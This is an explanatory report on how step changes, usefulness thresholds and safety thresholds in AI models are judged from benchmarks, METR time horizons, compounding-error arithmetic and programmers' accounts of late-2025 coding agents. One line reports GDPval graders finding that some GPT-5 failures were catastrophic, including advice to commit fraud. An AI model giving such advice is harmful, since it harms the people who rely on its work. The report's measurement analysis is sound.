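# How capability thresholds in AI models are identified from user experience and benchmarks

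## What is a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model can do something it could not do before, or can do it consistently enough for people to rely on it. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI models, wrote on 4 January that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 felt to him like an inflection point, where models "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line" and can solve a whole set of much harder coding problems. Four months later, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) quoted the phrase in *November Inflection* to explain why programmers had changed how they work.

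Willison's sentence describes both steady improvement and a sudden result. These can both be true, but only under some meanings of "threshold". People who report that a model has crossed a threshold may be making any of three different claims.

### Three meanings of the word

A *step change* is an improvement between two models that is larger than the earlier trend would predict. Anyone who claims one needs scores for several earlier models, because two scores show a difference and no trend. (If the rate of improvement itself rises and stays higher, the usual term is a *trend break*.)

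A *usefulness threshold* is the success rate above which handing a task to a model saves a given user time or money, so it depends on the user as well as the model.

A *safety threshold* is a level of dangerous capability, written down in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards. For example, GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That classification doesn't depend on how much Astra improved on its predecessor.

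An invented series of scores shows how these can differ. Suppose a developer releases five models, A to E, at regular intervals. A programmer tries each one on the same sort of job, which takes her 60 minutes by hand. Writing the instructions and checking the result takes her 30 minutes whether or not the model succeeds. If it fails, she discards the result and does the job herself. Her expected time with a model is therefore 30 minutes plus the failure rate times 60 minutes.

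| Model | Success rate | Gain over previous model | Expected time with the model | Compared with 60 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | – | 69.0 min | 9.0 min lost |
| B | 41% | 6 points | 65.4 min | 5.4 min lost |
| C | 47% | 6 points | 61.8 min | 1.8 min lost |
| D | 53% | 6 points | 58.2 min | 1.8 min saved |
| E | 59% | 6 points | 54.6 min | 5.4 min saved |

Each model scores six points higher than the one before, so the series contains no step change. The usefulness threshold for this programmer and this job is 50%, which falls between C and D. If she uses a model only when it saves her time, she gives C none of these jobs and D all of them, and she may well tell her colleagues that D has crossed a threshold. That would be true for her own work, but she would be wrong to infer that progress had sped up.

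A colleague who needs only 15 minutes to instruct the model and check its work breaks even at a 25% success rate. He was already handing over such jobs to model A and would notice nothing special about model D. For someone who needs 50 minutes, the break-even point is about 83%, so even a step change from 47% to 75% would not make the job worth handing over. Suppose the task is dangerous and the developer has committed to extra safeguards for any model that succeeds more than 55% of the time. Those safeguards would first apply to model E, even though it followed the trend and didn't change the programmer's routine.

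The launch of Claude Opus 4.5 looks similar. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported its testers' view that tasks near-impossible for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model only eight weeks older, were now within reach. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real Python programming problems, the new model at its highest effort setting beat Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 percentage points. Both facts could reflect a modest gain that carried the model past many people's break-even points, or a much larger gain confined to the hard tasks the testers had in mind. Anthropic published no success rates for those tasks. The testers were also Anthropic employees, although the company quoted similar remarks from customers with early access.

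GPT-5.2's results show why anyone claiming a step change has to name the measure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that the model scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, up from 76.3% for GPT-5.1, and 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, up from 17.6%. Only the puzzle result looks like a leap. Some of either gain may come from the settings, because OpenAI ran each model at its highest available reasoning effort, and GPT-5.2 had a higher level available than GPT-5.1.

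### Models, agents and harnesses

A *frontier model* is one that is among the most capable at the time of its release. Models lose this status quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, ranked Opus 4.5 second of 148 when it came out in November 2025. A year later, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* listed it as 61st of 240.

The models in this report are language models, which take in text and produce text. A *coding agent* is a language model that uses tools to read, write, run and correct code in a loop, with little step-by-step direction. When asked to fix a bug, it searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

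A language model cannot open a file or run a test by itself. It needs a *harness*, also called a scaffold, which is the software that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for coding. A good harness can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, and a stronger model can work with less help. According to Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 (2026), earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when the harness gave them extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots.

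Developers often change a model and its harness together, which complicates any report that "the model" has crossed a threshold. Anthropic upgraded Claude Code on the day it released Opus 4.5, and Fowler credited the change he saw to that model "coupled with the Claude Code harness". OpenAI likewise updated Codex when it launched Astra, which OpenAI said would make the agent faster at operating a computer. A user who found either new product better could not easily tell whether the model or the harness was responsible.

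### Benchmarks, saturation and time horizons

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In SWE-Bench Pro, which is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, a model is given an existing codebase and must change it to solve a realistic engineering problem. The score is the share of problems the model solves.

A benchmark result depends on the scoring rule as much as on the tasks. One task in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, has a traveller ask to change a basic economy booking. The airline's policy forbids such changes, and the expected answer is a refusal. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 found a way to change the flights within the policy, by first upgrading the booking to a higher cabin. The benchmark counted this as a failure. Two scoring rules can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports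 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% on AA-Briefcase, an office-work benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2% when graders used a checklist. On the same benchmark's Elo rating, a scale normally built from head-to-head comparisons, Fable 5.2 scored 1785 and Opus 5.5 scored 1800.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, GPT-5.1 scored 94% and GPT-5.2 scored 100%. The test could not have shown a gain of more than six points, however large the true difference between the two models. Even hard benchmarks can saturate within a year. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.5 at 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and gives the best score by any model as 100%. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described that benchmark as saturated, citing a 98% score. A step change in ability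 above that level would barely change the score.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time. METR, a research organisation that publishes the best-known series of time horizons, estimates each one by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths.

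### What each kind of evidence observes

Claims about thresholds rest on five kinds of evidence:

- Users' reports record what people who work with a model believe has changed in their own work.
- Case studies follow one piece of work closely, from the instructions a model received to what it produced.
- Benchmarks measure how often a model satisfies a fixed scoring rule on a fixed set of tasks.
- Combined indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimate a single score per model from many benchmarks together, and so pick up improvement that the benchmarks share.
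- Usage records count what people do with models, such as how many use them, how often and for what.

Claims about step changes, usefulness thresholds and safety thresholds need different kinds of evidence. Showing a step change requires a series of comparable scores, which user reports rarely provide. A usefulness threshold depends on a person's own costs, which benchmark scores don't measure. Evidence for a safety threshold has to bear on a criterion the developer wrote before the results came in, so a striking anecdote is relevant only if it fits the criterion's wording.

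Different kinds of evidence also conflict. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra a "generational leap" at its launch. On the same day, Willison (2026) relayed figures from the company Artificial Analysis, whose combined index put Astra at 61, level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Brockman was selling a product, which is a reason to discount his phrase, but an index averages many skills and can hide a large gain in a few of them.

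The same difficulty arises with Opus 4.5, even without a sales pitch. Willison and Fowler singled out this model, which has an ECI of 152, four points above Sonnet 4.5 and one point below a Google DeepMind model released six days earlier. If the ECI captured everything that mattered to programmers, the Google model should have drawn at least as much comment. Either the index doesn't measure something that programmers noticed, or something other than general ability, perhaps the harness, shaped their experience.

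Case studies are vivid but hard to generalise from. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an Anthropic engineer who asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model spent eight days coordinating more than 1,000 subagents, which are further copies of a model working on parts of the job. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage and an installer. This is good evidence that Fable 5.2 can do the task, but one attempt can't establish a success rate. To show that Fable 5.2 had crossed a threshold, the engineer would also have needed to give an earlier model the same task and see it fail.

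Workplace figures need similar care. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it said that the average ChatGPT Enterprise user reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. This is a claim about *uplift*, how much faster or better people work with a model than without it, but it relies on users' own estimates. Usage records avoid that problem, but they reflect more than a model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) reports nearly 700 million weekly ChatGPT users at the launch of GPT-5, a figure that also reflects price, habit and publicity. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026, so a record of public use would show a collapse and recovery that had nothing to do with the model's ability.

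### The main models and their dates

The table lists the models that matter most in the rest of this report. The release dates for four of the Claude models come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and those for three of the GPT models come from OpenAI's launch posts, including *GPT‑5.1* (2025). The month for Claude Mythos Preview comes from DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, and the dates for Astra and Fable 5.2 come from press reports.

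| Model | Release | Access | Source of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | General | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | General, paid users first | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | General | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | General, paid users first | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | General | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April 2026 | A handful of organisations | *Behold Mythos!* |
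| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | General, with safeguards; suspended 12 June, restored 1 July | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | In stages | Axios |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | General | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | General, with safeguards | Mediasat |

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, though Willison and Fowler both dated it to November. The new OpenAI model that programmers could use in November was GPT-5.1. The error is small, but it matters when matching a reported change in experience to a particular model.

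Public release can also lag behind the ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to a few organisations because it judged existing safeguards insufficient, then released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, less than three months later. Most users therefore got access in June to a level of ability that had existed since April at the latest. Their access is still incomplete. Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5.2, but when its safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model usually answers instead. Someone who tests Fable 5.2 on such questions may be describing the Opus model.

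## Why can a gradual gain feel like a sudden jump?

Steady improvement in a model can feel abrupt to its users for two reasons. First, a single mistake can ruin a long task, and the risk compounds with each step, so a slightly lower error rate per step lets the model finish much more often. Second, people tend to hand over a job only if doing so saves them time, so a model that falls just short of saving time is no more useful to them than one that falls far short.

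### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 gives the number of steps it can manage with a 50% chance of success, n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps completed at 50% success |
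|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 10 | 61% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 78% | 138 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 98% to 99% halves its error rate, though the gain would look trivial on a test of single steps. The number of steps the model can manage is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles. If a developer keeps halving the error rate, the accuracy gains shrink (one point, then half a point, then a quarter) while the length of task the model can complete keeps doubling.

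A gradual gain feels like a jump only on tasks of a certain length. Raising a model's per-step reliability from 98% to 99% lifts its success rate from 90% to 95% on a five-step task, and from almost nothing to 0.7% on a 500-step task. Two people comparing the same pair of models can therefore disagree about whether anything important has changed, because their tasks differ in length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress appear to be slowing when it isn't. It states that the formula assumes constant accuracy and no correction of mistakes, and it reports experiments on what happens in practice.

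The task was deliberately simple. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models kept their totals correct for many more turns than smaller ones, although most had similar accuracy on the first turn.

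Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but the more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, because a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the history. Larger models still had this problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't, even when every earlier total was wrong. A change in training can therefore remove a source of failure entirely, which could produce a real jump in capability as well as the appearance of one.

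In a final test, the researchers measured the most words each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If accuracy per step were constant, it would be about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. A fivefold difference in task length would then come from a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step, which few benchmarks could detect. These are 2025 models, and adding up numbers is very different from real work. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

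### When handing over a task pays

Let T be the time a person needs to do a job by hand, S the time to specify it for a model, and R the time to review the result. P is the chance that the model succeeds. If it fails, the person does the job by hand after all. The expected time with the model is S + R + (1 − P)T, which is less than T when

P > (S + R) / T.

For the programmer in the earlier example, whose 60-minute job takes 10 minutes to specify and 20 to review, this gives the same 50% break-even point as before. Suppose the job also takes the model 50 steps. At 98% accuracy per step, the model succeeds 36% of the time and she spends an expected 68 minutes, eight more than if she did the job herself. At 99%, the expected time is 54 minutes, which saves her six.

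A user's expected time on a task falls smoothly as the model's accuracy rises, and only her decision to delegate changes abruptly. A usefulness threshold therefore explains an abrupt change in how people work better than it explains one in how much they gain.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made a similar calculation for a wider range of work, using a new benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do the work. Other experts checked that figure, but it could still be too high or too low. Monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes for reviewing a model's attempt, which counted as a success if a grader preferred it to a human expert's work. The "try once, then fix it" estimate adds the model's running time, the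 review time, and the full 404 minutes multiplied by the failure rate. With those averages, the break-even success rate is about 27% or 28%, depending on how long the model runs.

| Model | Success rate | Expected time, calculated from the averages | Speed compared with an unaided expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 min | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 min | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 min | 1.08× |
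| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 min | 1.12× |

The threshold falls between GPT-4o and o4-mini. But o4-mini saves only about six minutes on nearly seven hours of work, which probably no one would call a breakthrough.

Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who keeps asking for new attempts before giving up. The break-even point stays the same, since every attempt takes the same time and has the same chance of success, but retrying increases both the losses below that point and the gains above it. With unlimited attempts, the expert works at 0.46 times her unaided speed with GPT-4o and 1.39 times with GPT-5. People who habitually retry should therefore feel a sharper change when a model passes their break-even point.

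That calculation treats attempts as independent, and they probably aren't. In METR's data, each model attempts the same task several times. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding that all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent. A model that has failed a task once is likely to fail it again, so retries help less than the formula implies. The calculation also errs in the other direction, as Patwardhan and colleagues themselves point out, because it ignores that a person usually improves the instructions after a failed attempt and reviews the next one faster.

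### Why users cross the line at different dates

The break-even formula leaves out several factors that vary a lot from person to person, such as the time needed to clean up after a failure. If a failed attempt takes C minutes to undo, the condition becomes P > (S + R + C) / (T + C). For the programmer above, 30 minutes of cleanup would raise the break-even point from 50% to 67%. A model with 99% accuracy per step would no longer be worth using, and she would have to wait for one with 99.5%.

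Failures that nobody catches can do far more harm. Graders judged roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval to be catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. The time estimates don't include the harm from such mistakes. But graders most often rated GPT-5's losing attempts as acceptable, though worse than the expert's. Someone who only wants a usable draft would count those attempts as successes and reach the threshold sooner.

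The GDPval estimate also leaves out the time needed to write instructions, because the benchmark supplies them in full. If an expert needed an hour to write them, GPT-5's break-even success rate would rise from 28% to 43%, above its actual rate of 39%. Shorter instructions would take less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length.

The model's price matters little, at least for tasks like these. A GPT-5 attempt cost under a dollar, while the expert's review cost $86, so making the model free would barely have changed the break-even point. *Agent economics*, a rough estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly concludes that reliability over long tasks matters far more than cheaper steps. Price can still be decisive when an agent runs for a long time on a job a person could do quickly. If each attempt costs as much as 12 minutes of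 the programmer's time, her break-even point rises from 50% to 70%.

Because of these differences, people could have the same experience years apart. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, estimated the delays from METR's early finding that time horizons doubled every seven months. For tasks of a given length, he estimated that 80% success would arrive about one year after 50%, and 99% about four years after 50%. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found a doubling time of about 4.3 months in METR's newer data, which would shorten those delays to roughly seven months and just over two years.

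Everyone whose break-even point lies between two successive models crosses it on the day the newer one is released, so some bunching is expected. But if people with very different jobs all report a threshold in the same month, differences in break-even points don't explain it well. Better explanations would be an unusually large gain, a shared change of harness, or people repeating what they have heard from each other.

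### Do the steps really fail independently?

The delays above depend on Ord's model, which applies the compounding formula to human time instead of steps. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person one day, it has a 25% chance of completing one that would take two days.

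The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, which can be tested against METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. Across models, however, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times shorter.

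Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model much worse. METR's statement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, where the model predicts 93. The 50% horizon was the highest METR had published, but the 80% horizon was slightly below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. On these numbers, users had a good reason to notice Opus 4.5 only if they were content with 50% success rather than 80%.

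Other curves narrow the gap but don't close it. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like an opponent's chess rating, instead of modelling the task as a chain of steps. In the simplest version, the odds of success equal the model's 50% horizon divided by the task's length. Hamilton (2026) instead fitted a Weibull curve, a standard extension of the half-life model with an extra parameter k. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on.

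| Curve | Predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Half-life (constant risk of failure) | 93 min |
| Length as a difficulty rating | 72 min |
| Weibull with k = 0.6, typical of AI agents | 44 min |
| METR's measurement | 27 min |

Some of the gap is probably measurement error. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and at the bottom of that range the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original task suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, so a few results could change the estimate a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also found that a penalty term in the fitting method had made the curves too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered 80% horizons generally.

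METR has since enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the number of tasks that take at least eight hours has risen from 14 to 31. In a reply to Moss, a METR researcher gave a newer 80% horizon of 42 minutes, which he thought was for Opus 4.5. That is closer to the prediction, but still well below it if the 50% horizon was around five hours.

### Error recovery and mixed difficulty

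In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's results had probably overturned his assumption of a constant risk. Every model had a k below 1, most of them around 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's k to be closer to the human value, which would have explained its unusual pair of horizons. He wrote that he was "pretty puzzled" that it wasn't.

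Error recovery is a natural explanation for a falling risk, because an agent that can notice and repair a mistake is less likely to fail a long task. Kwa, West and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than a version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Recovery alone can also produce the compounding jump. If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps but learns to repair half of them, its effective error rate falls to 1% and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%.

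But error recovery doesn't by itself explain the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. An agent that always repairs half its errors has a lower but still constant risk of failure, so its 80% horizon would still be about a third of its 50% horizon. Recovery widens the gap only if it works better later in a task, or better in long tasks than in short ones.

The mixed-difficulty explanation does not require this assumption. An agent could have a half-life of one hour on half of a benchmark's tasks and 40 hours on the other half, with a constant risk of failure within each task. Across the whole benchmark, its 50% horizon would then be about 3 hours 56 minutes and its 80% horizon about 43 minutes, less than a fifth as long. Failures on the hard tasks bring the overall success rate below 80% early on, while successes on the easy tasks keep it near 50% for hours. Ord had noted this possibility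 in a footnote to his original paper.

Opus 4.5's results look like an example of this. A commenter on the post that reproduced METR's statement noted that the model solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. The shorter tasks were mostly about cybersecurity. If length alone determined difficulty, the model should have done better on the shorter tasks.

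Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length can't show whether an agent's risk of failure falls during a task or tasks vary in difficulty, and proposes a test that might. If the risk is constant, succeeding at two one-hour tasks should be as likely as succeeding at one two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the risk falls during a task, succeeding at the two-hour task should be more likely, because its second hour is less risky than the first hour of a new task. The test gave no clear sign of a falling risk for any model in METR's repeated runs. For the five strongest models in the original data, the result was the opposite of what a falling risk predicts, but in the newer data that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

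The test assumes, among other things, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. Zhao is also the preprint's only author and relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code. Still, the test and the high agreement between repeated attempts make mixed difficulty the better-supported explanation for now.

Researchers disagree about how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Moss modelled this variation explicitly and estimated an 80% horizon of about five minutes for the same model that METR put at 42 minutes. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the variation because they fit it to all tasks of a given length together. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The published estimates therefore differ by roughly a factor of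 ten for anyone who needs a model to succeed most of the time.

Mixed difficulty also weakens the compounding explanation for sudden jumps. Under a single half-life, doubling the half-life raises success on a task at the old 50% horizon from 50% to 71%. In the two-part benchmark above, doubling both half-lives raises it only to 61%. Most of that gain comes from the hard tasks, where success rises from 7% to 26%, while success on the easy ones rises from 93% to 97%. A user who delegates a wide variety of work should therefore see a more gradual improvement than pⁿ suggests, though a user whose tasks are all similar could still see a sharp one.

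Time horizons can exaggerate a gain in another way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours requires a much larger gain. This may have made some earlier progress look more sudden than it was. It can't explain the reports of late 2025, because the best models' horizons were already measured in hours by then.

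## Which step changes have users reported since late 2025?

The best-known reports concern coding agents. Most come from experienced programmers describing their own work in the months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Willison became one of the most widely quoted of these programmers, but on release day he couldn't tell the new model's work from the older model's.

### From release day to January

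*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) describes a weekend spent using a preview of the model in Claude Code to prepare a new version of sqlite-utils, Willison's database tool. Opus 4.5 did most of the work, adding 2,022 lines of code and deleting 1,173 in two days. The preview expired on Sunday evening with a few jobs unfinished, so he switched back to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

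He thought Opus 4.5 was clearly excellent, but he couldn't say with confidence that he had found a meaningful difference between the two models in his work. He partly blamed himself, because he no longer kept a list of tasks that current models fail. He also wanted AI companies to publish prompts that failed on the previous model and succeed on the new one.

The weekend was a weak test because the two models did different jobs, and the leftover jobs may have been easier. But Willison did go back to the older model, whereas most of the later reports, including his own, compare the new models with memories of the old ones.

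In December he used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 to translate an HTML parser from Python to JavaScript in four and a half hours, which he said exceeded his expectations. By 4 January he was calling GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 an inflection point. He gave some reasons in LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026), published five days later: agents could now work for hours without getting worse, and they would finish a job if the user specified it well enough. They still made errors, but he found it trivial to get them to fix those errors.

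The same article quotes Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, calling the releases of November and December the "tipping point" at which AI got really good at generating code. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, said that in about May 2025 he was amazed when a prompt produced code that worked first time, but that he now expected it. He called the step from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 "massive".

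Early in 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert reported a "meaningful jump over the last few weeks" in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*. He had used coding agents for six to nine months, sometimes preferring Codex and sometimes Claude, and could now describe a program and have Claude Code build it directly. He placed the jump weeks or more after Opus 4.5 came out, so he suspected that a small product change had caused it. He also found the models much easier to use on new projects than in a company's existing code, where new features have to meet the company's standards.

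### Karpathy's reversal

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and head of AI at Tesla, publicly changed his mind about AI agents. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they "just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he complained that agents had no functioning memory and couldn't reliably handle complex computer tasks. He expected a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them.

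On 26 January 2026, Karpathy (2026) wrote in *LLM Coding Notes* that in November he did about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete and 20% with agents. In December agents did 80%, and the other 20% was edits and touch-ups. He called this the biggest change to his workflow in roughly two decades of programming, and thought Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. A month after these notes he went further, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

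That is hard to reconcile with Karpathy's own figures, since agents already did a fifth of his coding in November. The percentages also describe how he divided up his work, so a modest improvement that made agents worth using for many more of his tasks could explain the swing. Karpathy said the main benefit was taking on projects that he previously wouldn't have bothered with or didn't know enough to attempt, rather than working faster.

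The reversal was also narrower than the two quotations suggest, because he was criticising agents in general in October but writing about code in January. He still advised people to watch the agents "like a hawk" when the code mattered. The agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

### Which month, and which model?

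More reports followed in February. Willison's *10 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"*, a page on his blog, includes two of them. Paul Ford, a writer and former head of a software consultancy, wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. He said AI coding tools had been useful but clumsy until then, whereas now one could run for an hour and produce a whole website, flawed but credible. Max Woolf, who described himself as a sceptic about coding agents, was using them to rebuild scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library, in the programming language Rust.

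| Who | When they said it | When they think things changed | What they credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | 24 November 2025 | No clear change | – |
| Willison | 4 January 2026 | November | GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 |
| Orosz, in LeadDev | By 9 January 2026 | November and December | The models released in those months |
| Steinberger, in LeadDev | By 9 January 2026 | With GPT-5.2, so December | GPT-5.2 |
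| Lambert, in Interconnects | Early 2026 | Weeks after 24 November | Opus 4.5 in Claude Code |
| Karpathy, in The Decoder | 26 January 2026 | December | Claude and Codex |
| Ford, in Willison | February 2026 | November | Claude Code |
| Fowler | 1 May 2026 | November | Mainly Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, also GPT-5.2 |

Release dates explain some of the disagreement. Opus 4.5 came out six days before the end of November, so someone who took a week or two to notice a difference would naturally date it to December. People also used different products. If Steinberger is right that the big step came with GPT-5.2, Codex users couldn't have noticed it before 11 December, while Claude Code users could have noticed theirs in November.

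In a September talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) still dated the inflection point to November but corrected the model, naming Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as the two responsible. This fixes the chronology, but it credits a model that Steinberger thought was much weaker than its successor.

Even people who were paying close attention were slow to recognise the change. Willison said in May, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, that it "took a little while for this to become clear". In September he said that developers began to notice the change over the December holidays, when they had time to experiment. Fowler's page quotes Adam Tornhill, a programmer of almost four decades, who wrote code by hand for the last time in late 2025 without knowing it would be the last.

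Willison also remembered the older model as worse than he had reported at the time. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, written on the anniversary of the release, Willison (2026) said that before Opus 4.5 he had corrected Claude Code so often that it didn't feel like a clear gain. Yet on the release weekend, he had worked as fast in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 as with Opus 4.5. Both accounts could be accurate if Opus 4.5 did better on harder jobs in the following weeks. The later account is good evidence that he came to rely on Opus 4.5, but he wrote it with hindsight, so the earlier one deserves more weight on how much Opus 4.5 improved on Sonnet 4.5.

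### How much does the agreement prove?

These writers read one another. Fowler quotes Willison, Willison collects posts by people who agree with him, and Lambert began by saying that he agreed with the "incredible amount of hype" already online. Addy Osmani's *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* quotes Karpathy and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and works for Anthropic. Fowler also repeats Willison's mistake of putting GPT-5.2 in November, which suggests he took the date from Willison. Programmers who noticed no change that winter had little reason to write about it, and wouldn't appear in Willison's collection.

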